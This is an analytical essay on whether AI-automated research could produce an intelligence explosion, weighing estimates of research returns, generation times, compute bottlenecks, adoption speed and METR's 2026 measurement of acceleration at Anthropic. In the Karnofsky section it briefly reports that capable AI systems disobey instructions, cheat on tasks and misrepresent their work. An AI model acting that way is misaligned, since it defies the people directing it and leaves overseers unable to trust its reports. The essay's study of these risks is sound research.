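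For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used each field's average rate of improvement to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
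|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all be true), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

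All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The SAT figure has an unusually weak basis. It combines a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

A single rate of improvement cannot show whether Jones's equation fits a field at all. Counting authors may also be a poor way to measure effort, because some write one minor paper while others spend years on the main problem. Erdil and colleagues used 66 years of data on productivity in the whole American economy and estimated r at about 0.25, but they could not show statistically that their measure of research effort had any effect on productivity. The chess data did show a statistically significant effect, but the amount of work people put into Stockfish may have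 depended on how promising the project looked, which would distort the estimate.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains the same results more plainly, and comes from the research organisation where the three worked. It gives the chess estimate the most weight and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion. It also notes that some of the other estimates measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The equation L = CA requires AI to run on less computing power, but the computer vision estimate measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how many examples a system needs. Epoch AI adds that the model leaves out the computing power used in experiments, which could make the case for an explosion look stronger than it is.

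Two papers from 2025 draw heavily on the 2024 estimates, so their agreement with those estimates adds little new evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates the work. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

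*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that software research has to sustain the explosion alone. In its model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that an r somewhat below 1 might not prevent an explosion if chips and investment also increase, though the simulation is not a new measurement of r.

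All these estimates also use data from a period when people did most of the research and the number of researchers grew fairly steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady as future work. An explosion would be an extreme case, with research effort increasing much faster than in any of the existing data.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains one way the old pattern could break down. Jones's equation has a constant λ, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. Trammell considers a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they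 would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Only so many researchers can do useful work at once, though better methods of dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit.

If those methods improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusion about r still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer. If they improve slower still, automation may lead to faster exponential growth but no lasting acceleration. In Trammell's model, an explosion still requires an r above 1, but that alone is not enough.

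AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results instantly. But copies also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Experiments could improve on the historical data. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for experiments, because the existing data are weak and the models may have the wrong form. It still finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1 for AI software.

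The most secure finding from the historical record is that estimates of r for software are several times higher than the estimate for the American economy. This makes a software-driven explosion much more plausible than one would guess from research in general. But the record does not establish whether r for AI research is above 1.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if AI could use each improvement the moment it existed. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", and his 2026 paper shows that including it changes the conclusions about singularities.

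Suppose that A starts at 1 and rises at a speed of A² a year. If improvements come into use continuously, A doubles in six months and becomes infinite after one year. If they come into use only once a year, A rises by 1² to 2 after the first year and by 2² to 6 after the second. It then reaches 42, 1,806 and, at the end of the fifth year, 3,263,442. A still grows much faster than exponentially, but it is finite at every date because it has risen by a finite amount a finite number of times.

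A true singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets this condition because each round takes half as long as the last. If no round could take less than six months, the rounds would take two years, one year, six months, six months and so on. After four years computers would be 16 times as fast, and their speed would then double every six months, growing exponentially but never becoming infinite.

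The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, and so on, the total never exceeds 1.65 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the corresponding result for Solomonoff's model. There is no singularity if the speed of computers rises in direct proportion to the number of rounds, but the threshold is only slightly above that, so a rise with the square of the number is more than enough.

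Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for a singularity when progress comes in rounds:

- All the generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
- The measure of ability, A, grows past every finite level as the rounds continue.

Faster growth in ability cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord gives an example with no singularity in which each round multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous and rapidly increasing gain, but the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A singularity does occur in another example, where each round adds less than the last but the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for round number n.

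How long AI takes to double in ability is not enough to show whether a singularity is possible, although people who watch for an explosion often track it. In the series that goes from 2 to 6 to 42, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there is no singularity because every round lasts a year. Rising growth rates have the same limitation. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, progress would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would not lead to a singularity.

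Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving how developers train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. AI could also shorten training times for its successors, a possibility Eth and Davidson examined, but each run would presumably still take some minimum time.

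If each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, an intelligence explosion would have four phases. At first, AI's ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may become exponential again, now at machine speed, if each round improves ability by the same proportion. Finally, ability levels off as AI approaches some limit. This sequence would fit Good's idea of an explosion if the two middle phases carried AI far past human ability in a short time, even though ability never becomes infinite.

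Ord's correction also means that measuring r over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. If the exponent in the continuous equation were fixed, measuring it once would be enough to predict the whole curve. Without that assumption, returns could be high now and fall later, or low now and rise later. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for a singularity. He also recommends looking at how returns are changing and how far generation times could fall, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

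### Why the models measure efficiency

Good's argument was about intelligence, but the models behind most estimates of r are about efficiency. A new program that does the same task with half the computing power is twice as efficient, so the same chips can do twice as much work. This makes the step L = CA possible. There is no similar rule for how many ordinary researchers equal one who is 10% more intelligent.

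Chalmers had noted that intelligence has no agreed scale, and this is a problem for the equations too, because the value of p depends on the scale. If A grows exponentially, p is 1, but the logarithm of A grows linearly, so on that scale p is 0 for the same AI systems. Chess progress, for example, can look steady in Elo points but explosive in odds of winning. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if an engine gains the same number of points every year, its odds of beating a player of fixed strength grow exponentially.

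Ord shows that the test for a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But some scales have a maximum. If a system stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes would become infinite, while its score would reach 100%. The infinite value would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

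Modelling efficiency avoids many of these problems, but it no longer models growth in intelligence. Ord describes the standard model as producing an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers grows while each remains as capable as before. He suggests that this may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. For example, they might improve training methods so that the same computing power produces a more capable system.

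However, the assumption that more labour can replace greater ability may be too strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models like Jones's for reducing research to a single quantity, efficiency. It models both which research tasks AI can do and how cheaply it can do them. If some tasks are beyond a system no matter how many copies of it are running, a cheaper version would not help with those tasks. Ord suspects that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might be weak in fields where there is no clear way to score an answer, because much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Efficiency could then grow without limit while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

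## Objections to a rapid explosion, and the replies

The equations for self-improvement describe one AI system, or one company's systems, developing their own successors. Critics of a rapid explosion usually point to factors outside that process, such as rival inventors, scarce computer chips or customers who are slow to change how they work. They dispute different parts of Good's argument, and some of the factors they cite would slow an explosion without preventing it.

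### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson's objection is about where improvement happens. He and Yudkowsky argued over it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning a fast, local increase in ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a statement in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would soon deliver technology that people would need decades to develop.

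Hanson expected AI to develop more the way industry did. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with gears, steam engines and railways. Each invention helped people build the next, and the work took many people decades or centuries.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company plans to keep its improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe the plan. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and the resulting bursts of progress have usually run out quickly. A company that works alone also gives up most of the innovations made elsewhere, so its own would have to be worth more than the rest of the world's.

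Hanson disputed Good's third premise, that each new AI can repeat the step, as it applies to a single system working alone. He did not deny that AI would help to improve AI.

Yudkowsky replied that people cannot redesign their own brains, but an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, a contrast he also drew from human evolution. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he said he expected either a fizzle or an explosion because anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The growth equations don't support this, because growth speeds up or slows down only gradually when p is close to 1.

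Progress since 2008 looks more like Hanson's picture in one respect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. But the transformer, the basic design of both models, came from a fairly simple idea, and much of the later gain came from more computing power. Like UberTool, an AI company uses its own product to build the next version, though it also sells that product and depends on others for chips and investment.

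Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt that one system will leave everyone else behind within weeks. But Good concluded only that machines would far surpass people, and an explosion spread across several companies and their suppliers would still fit that conclusion.

### Whether rapid growth can last

David Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI will approach human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* he questions whether rapid growth would then continue long enough to take AI far beyond it. Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

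Thorstad argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that the historical evidence is mostly against it. Each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold. He says AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as humans, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

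β measures this "fishing out", and progress can accelerate despite it if r is above 1, as in Thorstad's own example of chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if each doubling in transistors had also doubled the research labour. This calculation is as rough as the one for chess engines, and chip research needs factories as well as thought.

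Thorstad is more convincing about philosophers' arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad points out that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers.

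The history of computer chips weakens Bostrom's argument. He described the speed of improvement as the design effort applied to an AI divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each gain requires. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as AI improves, so growth is hyperbolic. He supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant human effort. That effort in fact rose 18-fold, which is evidence that recalcitrance increases.

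Thorstad also doubts that better computers make AI proportionately more intelligent. The number of transistors in leading chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The linear pattern depends partly on the scale, since chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

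Proponents of a rapid explosion could suggest measuring intelligence by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems now finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. But a system that can do a task a thousand times as long is not obviously a thousand times as intelligent, so Thorstad could fairly repeat his request for a clearer definition.

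His remaining objections concern bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot change, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could produce a "growth spurt" in AI. If AI improves only one of two algorithms that a model needs, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the compute, and further work on the first achieves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

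The usual reply is that AI will automate the bottlenecks too. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Progress may also be dangerously fast even if a bottleneck remains. Ord considered a constant tenfold speed-up enough to create many of the dangers of an explosion, and the process in which one tenth of the work cannot be sped up could approach that speed.

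Thorstad argues against growth over several orders of magnitude, ending with machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a chance of about 60% that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. Thorstad gives good reasons not to be confident of the enormous explosion, but much weaker reasons to dismiss one that produces three years of progress in under a year.

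### Karnofsky's chain of uncertain steps

Karnofsky's third objection in 2012 was that the institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears", meaning that many separate claims all had to be true. The scenario could therefore be unlikely even if each one was likely. For example, if a scenario requires five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%.

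He described several ways the chain might break. He had told Tallinn that specialised AI might overtake the institute's work. It might also change the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. The distinction between intelligent AI and friendly AI might also mean little. As far as he could tell, programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, so making it more intelligent and making it do what people wanted were the same job. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

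Multiplying probabilities in this way can mislead. The steps may not be independent, since several later steps are more likely if AI is very good at research. There may also be several routes to the same result, and their probabilities add up. For instance, an explosion could come from thousands of AIs training new models much as human researchers do now, without a sudden jump to AGI or a program that rewrites its own source code. Tallinn had also used this method against Karnofsky's own forecast.

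Events have since supported one of Karnofsky's predictions and undermined another. AI short of AGI has begun to help with safety, as he expected. Chan and colleagues mention systems that, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did. But intelligence and good behaviour have proved easier to separate than they seemed with Siri. Chan and colleagues also note that today's much more capable systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

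The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three of the claims that the current form of the scenario still combines: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI and so speed up progress, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. A critic can accept the direction of all three claims and still doubt that any of these changes will come so fast. The most developed argument against the speed of the first change concerns computing power.

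### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the supply of chips stayed the same, many of the new researchers might be stuck waiting for chips. This is an objection to Good's fourth premise, that nothing stops the process, and it applies specifically to an explosion driven by software.

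Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with an equation that economists use for combining labour and machinery. Let L be the amount of research labour, K the computing power available for experiments, and Y the resulting pace of research, with all three equal to 1 today. If labour and computing power have equal weights, then:

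Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output.

Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, leaving only the computing half of the sum, and Y approaches (½)^(−1), or 2. An unlimited number of researchers, however brilliant, could only double the pace of research. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is (½)^(−4), or 16.

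| Research labour | Pace if σ = 0.5 | Pace if σ = 0.8 | Pace if σ = 0.9 | Pace if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 17 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 14 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | 512 | No ceiling |

Raising σ from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the ceiling 32 times as high, but with ten times today's labour, the two values give almost the same pace. Early experience with AI researchers might therefore reveal little about where the ceiling is.

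Progress would slow after the ceiling was reached, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r must be above 2, because labour contributes only half of the research effort. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

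Whether an explosion can happen without more chips seems to depend on σ, and estimates vary widely. According to Forethought, studies of other parts of the economy give values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ from about 0.45 to 0.87. The implied ceilings range from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of between five and six times today's pace, and concluded that a software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

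Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily replace labour with computing power, they should have responded by using much more computing power for each employee, and they did. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes and chips need not be a bottleneck.

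They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs because smaller ones may not show what will work in a very large model. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay, although each unit of computing power became cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became relatively more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

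The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing power was divided between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption matters most for the lower estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the question.

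Forethought gives several reasons to expect σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changes by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

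The economic estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. If that is roughly right, a ceiling of 2 is far too low. The researchers were guessing, but the ceilings were estimated from factories, so they aren't direct evidence about AI research either.

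Another reply is that the supply of experiments grows during an explosion even if the supply of chips does not, because when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic would answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

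That is good evidence against a σ near zero, but not against a σ of 0.8. Companies also hired many more researchers during those ten years, which may have hidden some of the effect. Some of the progress may also have depended on using more computing power to train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites research in which better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If new algorithms mainly help very large models, progress in software would slow when models stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for improvements.

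Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. Chip shortages would then do little to stop an explosion from starting but could end it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. A range that wide seems appropriate, given how little the data can rule out.

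Training time could also be a bottleneck. Large runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Data are another constraint, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Many such checks also exist in AI research, but there are fewer in biology, where progress may have to wait for laboratory results.

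### Ramez Naam's case against a runaway loop

Another objection is that the feedback is too weak now, whatever the long-run ceilings. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. He argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and that each further step takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He is objecting to Good's third premise, since on his account each new AI would contribute too little to the next.

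Naam draws on the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which gives a smaller gap. The paper measures ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points on this index. The paper takes r to be about 1, so the next doubling of efficiency requires about twice as much research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

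The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's leading models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger.

The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains are spread over the same 16 points, each point adds only 2–4%, and the loop would need to be about 4–7 times stronger. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much AI really helps researchers, and the main evidence for that is researchers' own reports.

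Naam's conclusion reasonably describes the loop in September 2026, but it is less useful as a forecast. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

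### Slow change outside the laboratory

Even an explosion inside AI companies might not change the rest of the world quickly, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into useful products and getting people and institutions to adopt them. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it. This is an objection to the assumption that upheaval must follow soon after superintelligence, and it is consistent with all of Good's premises.

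Business surveys fit this view so far. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even if models improve quickly, deployment bottlenecks will still slow the automation of the economy.

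Some of the delay may come from the models rather than the institutions using them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. An AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would require less reorganisation than electric motors did. More capable AI may therefore be adopted faster than the history of electricity suggests.

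Slow adoption also gives only partial protection against the dangers of an explosion. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Slow institutions also make the danger worse when a threat spreads without anyone choosing to adopt it but the defence does not. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

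In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the disagreement about risk now comes from different views of how fast the physical world will change. A decade ago people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today even many who are relatively unworried expect it within five or ten years, but Cotra suspects they expect it to take a very long time to transform the world.

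She proposes a question to make the disagreement precise. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the average pace of the past two decades, would those fields make in each calendar year?

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months while physical technology changed little, then produce centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the view Cotra calls slow, AI must also automate physical work, including making its own chips, before progress can accelerate strongly, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science would speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

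The disputes about power and safety both depend on the answer to Cotra's question. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the others if a six-month lead in AI put its weapons centuries ahead, but rivals might still be able to resist if it put them only a year or two ahead. The answer also affects the case for slowing AI down, since a year's delay is much more useful if it gives people time to absorb a century of new technology.

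Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption addresses only part of Cotra's question. She asks how fast inventions would appear, and a laboratory may develop a new weapon or material long before most firms have a use for it. The speed of invention depends more on how much AI can reduce the need for slow experiments and how quickly it can obtain machines and materials. Past adoption of technology is weak evidence about either, because in every earlier case people did the research.

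In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) has come to doubt that discussion of AI safety should centre on an explosion. When he published Naam's essay two months earlier, he had called himself agnostic about whether one would happen. He expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon either way, and thought the AI of 2040 would look godlike even if progress were steady.

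## What has been measured inside AI companies

Naam and the economists whose model he used had to judge the strength of the self-improvement loop mainly from surveys, because AI companies publish little about the pace of their own research. More figures came out during 2026, ranging from no significant speed-up to a twelvefold one, partly because they describe different things. Good's argument is about how fast the models improve. If a company's engineers write eight times as much code, they may do only two or three times as much research, and its models may improve about twice as fast.

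### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training runs, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

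Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

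Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence Anthropic let METR publish comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score the economists used. Bot Mutiny reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

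The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to count. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

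Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These newer models continue the steeper climb, which makes it less likely that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise carried on at the old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. But some of the change may still be a leap. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

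METR also checked a claim Anthropic had made publicly a few months earlier, in its risk report of August 2026, that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. The uncertainty was too wide for anyone to show whether the figure was above or below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning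 threshold.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR said this estimate was very uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

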